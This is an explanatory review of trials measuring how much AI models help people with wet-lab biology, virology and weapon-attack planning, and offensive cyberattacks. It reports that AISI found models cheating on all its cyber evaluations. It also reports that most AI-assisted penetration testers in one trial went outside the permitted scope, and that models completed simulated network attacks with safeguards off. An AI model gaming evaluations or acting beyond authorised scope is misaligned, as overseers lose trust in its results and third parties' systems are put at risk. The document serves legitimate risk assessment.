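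The raw risk ratio for the core sequence was 0.79, so the estimate of 1.32 depends heavily on results from the other tasks. That is reasonable if AI helps with all of them in similar ways, but less so if a model gives good advice about growing cells and bad advice about cloning DNA, as the participants' conversations suggest. Other versions of the statistical model gave broadly similar overall estimates, but their estimates for individual tasks varied more. The estimate of 1.42 is probably a better guide to the average effect than the four-to-five comparison, though it provides little information about any particular task.

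Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks, all except micropipetting, into smaller steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps, all but the final step of molecular cloning. This count overstates the strength of the evidence because the steps are far from independent. Anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones, and the same people attempted several tasks. A statistical model of how far participants progressed gave a probability of between 81 and 96 per cent that AI helped, depending on the task.

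AI therefore probably helped novices get started and make progress, even when they did not finish. Given more time, some of them might have completed their tasks. Alternatively, AI may have helped mostly with the early steps, such as choosing an approach and asking for materials, and novices may then have got stuck at the same hard steps as everyone else.

### What forecasters expected

Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*) surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions. The respondents forecast that 12 per cent of people would complete the core sequence with only the internet and 27 per cent with AI.

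Both figures were much too high. The forecast rise from 12 to 27 per cent is a gain of 15 percentage points, far above the upper end of the trial's interval at 6.9. As a risk ratio, the same forecast is 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many additional novices would succeed because of AI. They may have been right that AI roughly doubles a novice's chance of success, although the trial's best estimates are lower.

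Much of the error came from misjudging how hard the tasks were. A forecaster who expects AI to double the success rate will overestimate the gain if they overestimate the rate without AI. Benchmark scores do not help with this part of the forecast because they do not measure how often beginners fail without AI.

### Smaller laboratory studies

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory spent three days trying to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five had only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1, which is one generation older than the models in the larger studies.

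On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about half the time. After a second attempt, four people with AI had succeeded. The paper reports a total of three for the group without AI, but one success on the first attempt and one on the second add up to two. Experts helped people who got stuck, so the successes do not show what a novice could do with AI alone.

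The pilot is more useful for showing how people used AI. The researchers first tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, expecting it to suit beginners better than text. Volunteers found it distracting, and it kept giving instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Those mistaken instructions seemed to stop with o1, but people complained that its answers were so long and detailed that reading them slowed the work.

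The UK AI Security Institute has also run laboratory studies and reports that novices with a model can succeed at hard tasks. Without a success rate for novices who had no model, this doesn't show that AI caused the success. The institute also found that people who interacted with the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed.

### Why AI helped less in the laboratory

Chance probably does not explain the whole gap between the computer study and the laboratory trial. Accuracy on the computer tasks was about 3.5 times as high with AI, with an interval of roughly 2.4 to 5.3. For a typical laboratory task, the estimated ratio was 1.42, with an upper bound of 2.62. The intervals barely overlap, and the models were nearly the same, so the gap more likely comes from the tasks or from how people used AI for them.

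Many people would first suspect that hands-on skill explains the trial's result. Some laboratory skills are tacit: people learn them by watching and practising, and they are hard to teach through text. Participants in both groups of the trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

Tacit skill may well explain why so many novices failed, but it does not explain which tasks AI helped with. If it were the main obstacle, AI should have helped least with the tasks that need it most. Yet AI helped most clearly with cell culture, which requires careful technique and the ability to tell by eye whether cells are healthy. The AI group did slightly worse at molecular cloning, which involves more paper-and-computer work, such as choosing the right pieces of DNA. When planning the study, Hong and colleagues had assumed the reverse, that AI would raise the success rate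 from 58.5 to 85.5 per cent for cloning and only from 53 to 58 per cent for cell culture.

Participants may also have been bad at getting useful help from the models. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an easy way to ask what unfamiliar equipment does. The group's confidence that AI was helping fell between the second and eighth weeks, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

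It is unclear whether using AI more would have helped. Hong and colleagues found that participants who used it one standard deviation more had 1.39 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. That interval is consistent with no benefit, and also with the UK AI Security Institute's finding that heavier users did better. Neither result shows that heavier use caused success. Hard-working people may consult a model more and also succeed more often for other reasons, while people who are stuck may consult it more because they are failing.

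Weak elicitation is also an incomplete explanation, because the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study had the same problem, often doing worse than the models alone, and still gained a lot from AI.

A bigger difference is that the computer study supplied the questions. Someone who understood the biology had already identified the problem, described it precisely and, in many cases, listed the possible answers. A novice in the laboratory has to identify and describe the problem herself, then judge the model's reply without a list of options. A model can therefore answer test questions very well and still be little help to someone who does not know what to ask.

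The data in test questions may also be too tidy. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) points out that many existing benchmarks use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, whereas everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations. OpenAI therefore introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. This should better test whether a model can interpret results, but someone still has to produce the data and decide to ask about them.

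One result from the computer study suggests another reason. On the long virology design problem, novices scored 53 per cent with AI and 58 per cent without it, not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues think AI didn't raise scores because everyone was given the key scientific paper, so AI could no longer help by finding the relevant information. If AI helps novices largely by finding information, it should help less in a trial where people without AI have up to 156 hours to search for themselves. In the computer study, novices without AI had at most 90 minutes per question on four of the six sets of questions, and their scores barely improved as they worked.

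AI seems to help professionals less in laboratories too, so inexperience cannot be the only reason it helps novices less there. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less with laboratory work. Better advice cannot always shorten the time experiments take, such as the time cells need to grow.

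For molecular cloning, the best-supported explanation is that the models' advice was often wrong. Hong and colleagues found that the models frequently suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. When the UK AI Security Institute tested models by themselves, the models could find the DNA sequences for a design but struggled to put them together in the right order.

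Bad advice is especially harmful to people who cannot recognise it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, because the models usually outperformed them. On the cloning task, however, deferring to the models would have led people to order the wrong materials and lose days before discovering the mistake.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the trial participants' conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND. They also found that incorrect advice was common and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. In their comparison, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for joining them, while a 2026 model got both right.

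Of the five tasks, the 2025 result for cloning is the most likely to be out of date. Wrong advice probably cancelled out some of the help AI could have given, and newer models seem less likely to make the same mistakes. Better advice would not guarantee success, however, since novices would still have to do the physical work and check the result. Wrong advice also cannot explain why 82 per cent of the internet group failed at cloning.

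## Virology planning across generations of Claude

An eight-week laboratory trial would take too long to repeat for every new model. Written virology plans are quicker to test, and Anthropic has asked people to write them with several generations of Claude. Outside coding, these trials come closest to measuring uplift repeatedly on one kind of task. But most groups had only about ten people, and during 2026 Anthropic came to rely more on other evidence.

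### Plans for acquiring a weapon

In 2025 Anthropic ran two trials of how much Claude helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon, one with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one with the Claude 4 models. Each group had 8 to 10 people. According to the system cards, people with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 2.1 times as high as people with only the internet. In the Claude 4 trial, the average score was 25 per cent with only the internet, 42 per cent with Sonnet 4 (about 1.7 times as high) and 63 per cent with Opus 4 (about 2.5 times as high).

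Sonnet 4's ratio is lower than the older 3.7 Sonnet's, but this may reflect the control group's scores rather than less help from the model. If the Claude 4 control group had averaged 20 per cent instead of 25, Sonnet 4's ratio would have been 2.1, the same as 3.7 Sonnet's. In a group of ten, one or two weak plans could make that difference.

A plan that earns 63 per cent of the points can still contain a mistake that would make it fail, so a ratio of scores is not a ratio of success rates either.

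### Critical failures in a virology protocol

In a later trial that counted such mistakes, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or biodefence, to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus, a task with a published solution. Graders marked each protocol out of 96 points and checked it for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail. Participants had 16 hours over three or four days.

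| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Deadline | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 days | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 days | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 days | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 attempts | – | 4.0 |

The Opus 4.5 trial had a control arm of 11 people with only the internet. A different six people were the control arm for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic says that biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than those six, but it shows the control averages only on a chart. *Section 2*, a set of online notes on the system card, gives the average share of points as 0.27 for a control group and 0.68 for Mythos Preview working alone.

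No participant produced a complete protocol. Anthropic had decided to treat the result as notable if people with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, and even the Mythos Preview group averaged far more.

### Why the newer Opus did worse

Opus 4.6, the newer model, did much better than Opus 4.5 on Anthropic's test of designing RNA sequences and predicting how well they work. But the biologists who used Opus 4.6 averaged one more critical failure than those who used Opus 4.5.

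Chance could easily explain the gap of 1 between the groups. Anthropic's text gives no standard deviations, but its figures imply a minimum for the Opus 4.6 group. The best protocol in that group had two critical failures, compared with an average of 6.6. Even if the other nine people had all done equally well, the standard deviation would be about 1.6. If scores in the Opus 4.5 group varied as much, the gap is at most about 1.4 standard errors.

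The groups differed in more than the model they used. The Opus 4.5 group had an extra day to reconsider its plans, though no more working hours. The groups were also made up of different people, and Anthropic does not say whether it assigned them at random. Anthropic labels only Mythos Preview as a helpful-only version in this trial. If the Opus 4.6 group used a version that sometimes refused to answer, the refusals would have made Opus 4.6 look weaker and Mythos Preview's improvement over it look larger.

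Comparing each group with its own control group would remove some bias. If the control group with four days also made fewer mistakes than the one with three, the deadline or the choice of people would probably explain the difference between the Opus models. But the control groups were small too, so this correction would make the result even less precise. With a standard deviation of 1.6 in all four groups, the standard error of the comparison would rise from about 0.7 to 1.1.

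The improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is more convincing. The gap of 2.3 critical failures would still be about two standard errors if the standard deviation were as high as 2.6. But people with Mythos Preview averaged only 1.3 fewer critical failures than people with Opus 4.5, which is less than two standard errors even with a standard deviation of 1.6. The size of the apparent progress therefore depends heavily on which older model is the baseline.

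These trials support the modest conclusion that the strongest model of April 2026 probably helped biologists more than at least one of its predecessors. They do not show that uplift rises with every release, or that it fell between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A model can also improve in general without improving at the steps where its users make mistakes.

### From fewer mistakes to a working plan

The practical value of 2.3 fewer critical failures is unclear, since a protocol with four is as useless in practice as one with six. A simple calculation shows why the decline could still matter. Suppose each of the 18 critical failures were equally likely and independent of the others.

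| Average critical failures | Protocols with none, under this assumption |
|---|---|
| 6.6 | 0.03% |
| 4.3 | 0.7% |
| 1.8 | 15% |

On this assumption, the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview makes a flawless protocol about 27 times as likely, but a trial with a dozen people would almost certainly have no successes with either model. After another improvement of about the same size, a trial that large would average one or two successes, which might look like a sudden jump.

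The assumption is unrealistic because some steps are much harder than others. If everyone fails at the same four hard steps, the average number of failures can fall from 6.6 to 4 while success remains just as unlikely. To tell whether this happened, outsiders would need to know how often people failed at each step, which Anthropic might reasonably keep secret. Someone with a perfect protocol would still have to do the laboratory work, which Anthropic says remains difficult even for experts.

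Mythos Preview alone did about as well as the biologists using it. Its five attempts had between three and five critical failures each and scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of those biologists. So there is no sign that the biologists improved the average protocol, although the best biologist's protocol had only two critical failures, fewer than any of the model's own attempts.

This is similar to the computer-based biology study, in which models often did better alone than novices did using them. If the pattern holds, developers could estimate average performance on written planning by testing the model alone. They would still need human participants to measure what the best users can achieve.

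### An open-ended task

Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to ten PhD-level biologists and asked them to develop a detailed plan for a catastrophic biological attack in up to 16 hours. Several outside experts graded each plan. They judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed, and considered the results consistent with those from earlier generations of models. Anthropic calls this an uplift trial but doesn't describe a comparison group that worked without AI or with an older model.

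Mythos Preview seemed to help more with the protocol task than with the open-ended plan, perhaps because the protocol task has a known answer. A model that is better at finding and combining published knowledge should reduce mistakes on such a task. An open-ended plan depends more on choosing a workable idea, and the graders noticed that Mythos Preview sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without challenging it. Experts who tested the model could usually steer it towards largely feasible scenarios, which suggests that the plan's feasibility depended on the user's own judgment.

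The measurements also differed in sensitivity. A count of critical failures can fall from 6.6 to 4.3, but a verdict that no plan would work changes only when someone produces a plan that would. The graders' impression of no change is therefore weak evidence that uplift on the open-ended task did not change.

### Expert ratings

Anthropic also asks specialists to test its models and rate the uplift from 0 to 4. A 0 means the model adds nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple web searches, and a 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time. A 3 means using it is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it offers insights that few experts could provide. More than a dozen experts rated Mythos Preview, and the median score was 2. Two biology experts gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4.

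These ratings are informed guesses about uplift, because the experts do not also do the work without the model. They may also be too high where an expert knows least. Several of Anthropic's testers thought Mythos Preview helped most in areas they knew little about, but one warned that people may be worse at noticing errors there.

In September, Anthropic again reported a median of 2 among biology experts, this time for Mythos 5.1. The amount of help could still have changed, because "saves meaningful time" could describe saving a day or a month.

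Comparisons by people who have tested two models are more informative. Two experts who had also tested Opus 4.6 raised their feasibility ratings for the same scenario after using Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic reported that a panel from the consulting firm Deloitte found Mythos 5 more capable overall than Mythos Preview. But the biology experts who tested both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated Mythos 5.1 the same or lower.

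Anthropic's tests without human participants gave slightly different results, with Mythos 5.1 modestly outperforming Mythos 5. One possible reason for the difference is that most of the experts used an early helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic suspects that some weaknesses were more pronounced in that version. The experts may therefore have underrated the released model.

### What replaced the virology trial

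Anthropic reports no virology protocol trial for Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1, so the table above has no results for either model. The next table shows how much of the human testing in each system card included people working without AI.

| Model | Date | People working without AI | Other human testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 6, on the virology protocol | Expert ratings; 10 biologists planning an attack |
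| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 3, on a chemistry task | Expert ratings; 5 teams planning an attack; 6 biologists paired with AI specialists |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | No results reported | Expert ratings; attack planning by Anthropic's own science fellows; 5 biologists paired with AI specialists |

The chemistry trial compared seven PhD chemists using Mythos 5 with three who had only the internet. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" but no scores. With three chemists in the control group, a trial can reach statistical significance only if the two groups' scores barely overlap. Even if all seven chemists with the model had beaten all three without it, that result would happen by chance once in 120 trials.

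Five teams used Mythos 5 to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Each team had a biologist, someone with operational expertise and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. Their reports may not reflect actual uplift, since developers in METR's study felt faster with AI while working more slowly.

Anthropic says it may skip demanding tests such as uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. That exception does not clearly apply to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic describes as its most capable model at the time. The system card lists uplift trials among the methods used for Mythos 5.1, but it gives no result for people working without the model.

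### Biologists paired with AI specialists

Anthropic considers the results of a harmless task the strongest single sign that Mythos 5 might be able to replace rare expertise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

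Anthropic took this to suggest that Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But every team had the model, so the exercise did not measure how large that advantage would have been without it. The ranking is also weak evidence, because two generalist teams would take the top two places one time in five even if all six teams were equally good.

Anthropic repeated the task with Mythos 5.1, using two specialist teams and three generalist teams. This time the specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists'. The best generalist team also beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Both exercises fit the idea that AI narrows the gap between generalists and specialists. To measure by how much, Anthropic would also need specialist and generalist teams working without the model.

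The graders for Mythos 5 also estimated that the teams' work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. At eight hours a day, the average is about 36 times the 16 hours the teams had. But this was probably a Cadillac task, which the teams would not have attempted in 16 hours without a model, so the ratio likely overstates the value they gained.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the November system card, quotes results from a larger exercise. Sixteen participants worked on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and 16 on one about rare-earth elements. Twenty-seven of the 32 said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. The quoted passages include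 no results from people working without AI.

Working-day estimates are probably not comparable between exercises. The estimated saving was 72.5 days with Mythos 5 and 15 with Mythos 5.2, and a change of task is a much more plausible explanation than a collapse in uplift. The rise from 8.4 to 15 days is better evidence of progress, if the tasks and the graders' standards were the same for both models. Even then, graders may be reacting partly to how much a team wrote. No report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so more work had not produced a convincing plan.

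### Uplift and the replacement of experts

Anthropic uses this evidence to decide whether a model has crossed either of two thresholds in its safety policy. The lower threshold, CB-1, is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 as having reached it. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do far more damage, and Anthropic has concluded that none of the Mythos models has crossed it.

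The definition of CB-2 changed between April and June. In the Mythos Preview card, it covered a model that could "significantly help" capable attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. In the Mythos 5 card, it covers a model that can functionally substitute for the scarce expertise that currently limits the development of such weapons.

Under the new wording, Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 does not cross CB-2, even though it thinks the model without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. The model might have crossed CB-2 on a literal reading of the April definition. Anthropic had already said in April that it did not intend that reading, because many existing models would qualify, and that it would probably revise the policy, so the change was not a surprise exemption for Mythos 5. But a model below CB-2 can now give experts a lot of uplift.

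It also makes an ordinary control arm less useful for the decision, because a comparison with people who have only the internet cannot show whether a model is as good as a world-leading specialist. Anthropic could test that directly by comparing teams that have the model with teams that have such a specialist and no model. Its paired exercises are similar, but they give the model to both kinds of team.

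### How much evidence is behind the decision

The judgment that Mythos 5.1 does not cross CB-2 depends largely on a small number of people. Only three chemistry experts rated the model. Two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a 0. The paired exercise had five teams and was graded by independent experts. Anthropic does not describe any outside organisation reviewing the biological evidence as a whole, although METR tested the model's ability to do AI research.

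Tests without human participants cannot easily fill this gap. On a set of virology questions with images, experts average 22 per cent, while Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent and Mythos 5.1 scored 58. Such a small change at that level is weak evidence of whether a model can plan a research programme. Anthropic also intends to drop a test of whether models can design DNA that evades screening, because it doubts that the scores reflect whether the designs would work.

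The RNA design test may understate what the models can do. It allowed Mythos 5.1 two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, and a determined attacker could easily spend more. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure when Anthropic allowed 24 hours and two million tokens and also supplied earlier attempts to learn from. Because Anthropic made these changes together, the results don't show how much the larger budget helped by itself.

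Anthropic acknowledges that short tests may miss risks from general improvements that make biological research more productive, and says its doubts about the helpful-only version modestly reduce its confidence. It argues that the model remains below CB-2 because testers kept finding the same faults: few new ideas, overoptimistic plans and errors that only an expert would catch. These consistent reports are reassuring, although experts who can spot such faults may also be best able to work around them.

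The decision matters less for ordinary users, because Anthropic gave Fable 5.1, the general-release version, the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. But safeguards would not help if someone stole the underlying model. In June, Anthropic said a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities through such a theft.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not cross CB-2, but wants Anthropic to say what result would have changed its mind. He doubts that a series of modest improvements will show in advance when somebody has found a way around the models' weaknesses. Anthropic did set a numerical rule for expert ratings in April. If at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, gave a model the top score of 4, Anthropic would treat that as a meaningful sign that the model might have reached CB-2. Only three chemistry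 experts rated Mythos 5.1, so if the rule were applied to them alone, all three would have had to give it a 4.

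## Offensive cybersecurity: assisted people and unaided models

Offensive cybersecurity means breaking into computer systems, whether criminally or with the owner's permission. Much of the evidence about AI in this field comes from models working alone on simulated networks. In 2026, a trial with 2025 chatbots found little clear benefit to people attempting whole attacks, while newer models were completing whole attacks by themselves in these simulations.

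### RAND's trial with 2025 chatbots

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) between September 2025 and January 2026 to find out how much AI helps attackers below expert level. About half of the 157 participants could use AI, and the rest could not. The models were released between February 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and August 2025 (GPT-5).

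Participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of challenges that together make up a complete attack. AI mostly had no statistically significant effect on whether they finished a chain. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among people with a technical background. Almost everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI, a floor effect like the one in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

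An 18-point gain would matter a great deal if real, but the trial was too small to establish it. If half the participants were novices, there would be about 39 novices in each arm, and if around half of them finished the chain, the margin of error on their gain would be about 22 points. The gains of novices and technical participants differed by 13 points, with a margin of error of about 31 under the same assumptions, so the trial is weak evidence that novices benefit more. Technical participants may also have had less room to improve on the easiest chain, if many of them could finish it without help.

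Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These differences were not significant either, and the comparison includes only people who finished. If AI helped some weaker participants finish, the finishers with AI would be less skilled on average, and the comparison would understate how much time AI saved.

### Early-stage and execution uplift

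AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to carry on. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, where AI helps with every part of the task.

It is impossible to tell from completion rates alone whether AI helps people at one stage of a chain or at every stage. Suppose a chain has three stages. Without AI, 40 per cent of people pass the first stage and half of those remaining pass each of the next two, so 10 per cent finish. That share would rise to 20 per cent if AI doubled the pass rate at only the first stage, or if it raised the pass rate at every stage by about a quarter.

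The difference matters when the last stage is very hard. If only 1 per cent of the people who reach it pass, doubling the pass rate at the first stage raises completion from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent. A trial of this size would probably record no finishers in either group, even though AI had doubled the number of people who reached the last stage. A later model that could do the last stage would help everyone who reached it at once.

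How far the results apply to real attackers also depends on whether AI gave novices skill or motivation. If it mainly kept volunteers from giving up, the results apply poorly to determined criminals, who would persist anyway, but fairly well to people who are merely curious. RAND advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers and to keep fixing known weaknesses.

Half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40 per cent of those (about a fifth of all AI users) had to send three or more follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues think the refusals made participants less efficient. The trial compared AI only with no AI, so it doesn't show how much larger the effect would have been without refusals. But it better reflects what an ordinary user of a public chatbot could have done in late 2025 than a test with safeguards off would.

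### The same challenges with an AI agent

The trial's results appeared on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, RAND published Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, which largely overturned the trial's practical implications. The researchers had given the same challenges to Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The trial's human participants had eight hours.

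The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process hung. From this they conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do what neither novices nor fairly skilled users could do with the chatbots of 2025.

That conclusion is probably right for these challenges, but RAND did not test it on novices. Unlike a researcher who helped design a challenge, a beginner may not know when an agent has stalled or when it has really succeeded, though the agent or a chatbot could explain much of this to her. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on the target, so at least one of the quick solutions did not start from scratch.

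The re-test used newer models than the trial and ran them as agents that execute commands and react to the results, whereas people in the trial had to carry advice from a chatbot to the computer themselves. RAND's comparison does not show how much each change contributed to the difference in results. Running the trial's 2025 models in Claude Code on the same challenges would help separate the two effects. If those models also did well, the trial would have understated what 2025 models could do, as well as what later models could do.

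### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026 it reported results from The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. The attack takes 32 steps, and a human professional typically needs about 20 hours for it, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

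*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step hack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed. With ten attempts each, a gap as large as the one between 3 and 6 completions would occur by chance alone more than a third of the time.

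AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no planted way in. The institute's chief executive had expected it to go unsolved for much longer than it did. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's two newest models succeeded in every completed run. Constantin (2026) gives the number of runs in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

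| Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

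With twelve successes in twelve runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate on this range starts at about 74 per cent. The attacks were also cheap: the median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and cost $429 and took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) lists the conditions that made success easier than it would be against a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security staff or AI system responded to the attack. One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A setup error also gave the models better starting access than AISI intended.

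The network was also unusually small, had no real users or old, forgotten systems, and did not rely on cloud services as most organisations do. Such complications could make a real network harder for a model to understand, much as large codebases were harder to understand in METR's first coding trial. But forgotten systems could also make a network easier to enter, because they often have known weaknesses.

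These conditions limit what Zero Energy shows about real attacks, but they don't explain why two models always succeeded where GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The advance between the models was real, but its size is harder to judge because gradual improvement at each step can cause a sudden jump in how often a long attack succeeds. A model that gets each of ten necessary steps right 70 per cent of the time completes about 3 per cent of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes about 90 per cent.

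Tests with many separate challenges show more gradual change. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates the security risks of AI models, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 per cent on challenges Irregular classed as easy, from 15 to 30 per cent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top difficulty class. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the labels may not closely match how difficult the challenges are for a model.

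The token budget for a test matters nearly as much as the model. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research estimates that the length of hacking task that models can complete in 50% of attempts has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, with length measured as the time a human expert would need. GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, an increase equal to about ten months of progress on Lyptus's trend. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens, so an older result with a small budget may understate what even the older model could do.

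Unaided scores can also be too high if a model finds a shortcut the test's designers did not intend. In July 2026 AISI said it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

### A trial with a 2026 model

In November, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published *Beyond Automation*, a randomised comparison using a 2026 model. They recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses). They paired participants with similar experience and gave one randomly chosen member of each pair access to AI. Everyone then had eight hours to test the same simulated network.

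The AI group used Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model. Yu and colleagues chose it partly because it did not often refuse to help with authorised testing. Experts checked each weakness participants reported and gave it 1 to 8 points for severity.

| Result | Without AI | With AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 27 | 66 | 76 |
| Mean number of valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
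| Found a weakness inside the internal network | 15% | 65% | No |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI got results inside the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without it. If we treat the two groups as independent, people with AI were 4.3 times as likely to get such results (95 per cent interval roughly 1.5 to 13), and their success rate was 50 percentage points higher (95 per cent interval about 24 to 76). Both intervals are wide, but they are well above no effect.

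This is much stronger evidence of uplift than RAND found, but the whole difference can't be attributed to the newer model. Yu and colleagues' participants were experienced, the model worked as an agent, refusals were rare, and the score gave credit for partial success. All 40 participants also gained a foothold in the outer part of the network, so there was no floor effect at the first stage.

The agent working alone scored higher than the average person using it but did not get inside the internal network. Yu and colleagues see this as a sign that people and models achieve more together than separately. In some sessions, a person moved the agent off a target where it had stalled, and it then got further elsewhere. But they describe only one unaided run. If the agent alone had the same 65 per cent chance of getting inside as the people using it, a single run would fail to get in about a third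 of the time.

Relying on the model also had drawbacks. Experts rejected about a quarter of the findings that the AI group submitted, and 15 of its 20 members tested systems outside the permitted area, compared with 2 of the 20 people without AI. Testing outside the permitted area is a serious fault in a professional tester, but it would not hinder a criminal.

### Who gains more

Results from a hacking contest conflict with RAND's tentative finding that novices gain most. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes NeuroGrid, a three-day event run by the training company Hack The Box. The analysis compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. The AI teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams. Results were weaker among less skilled teams.

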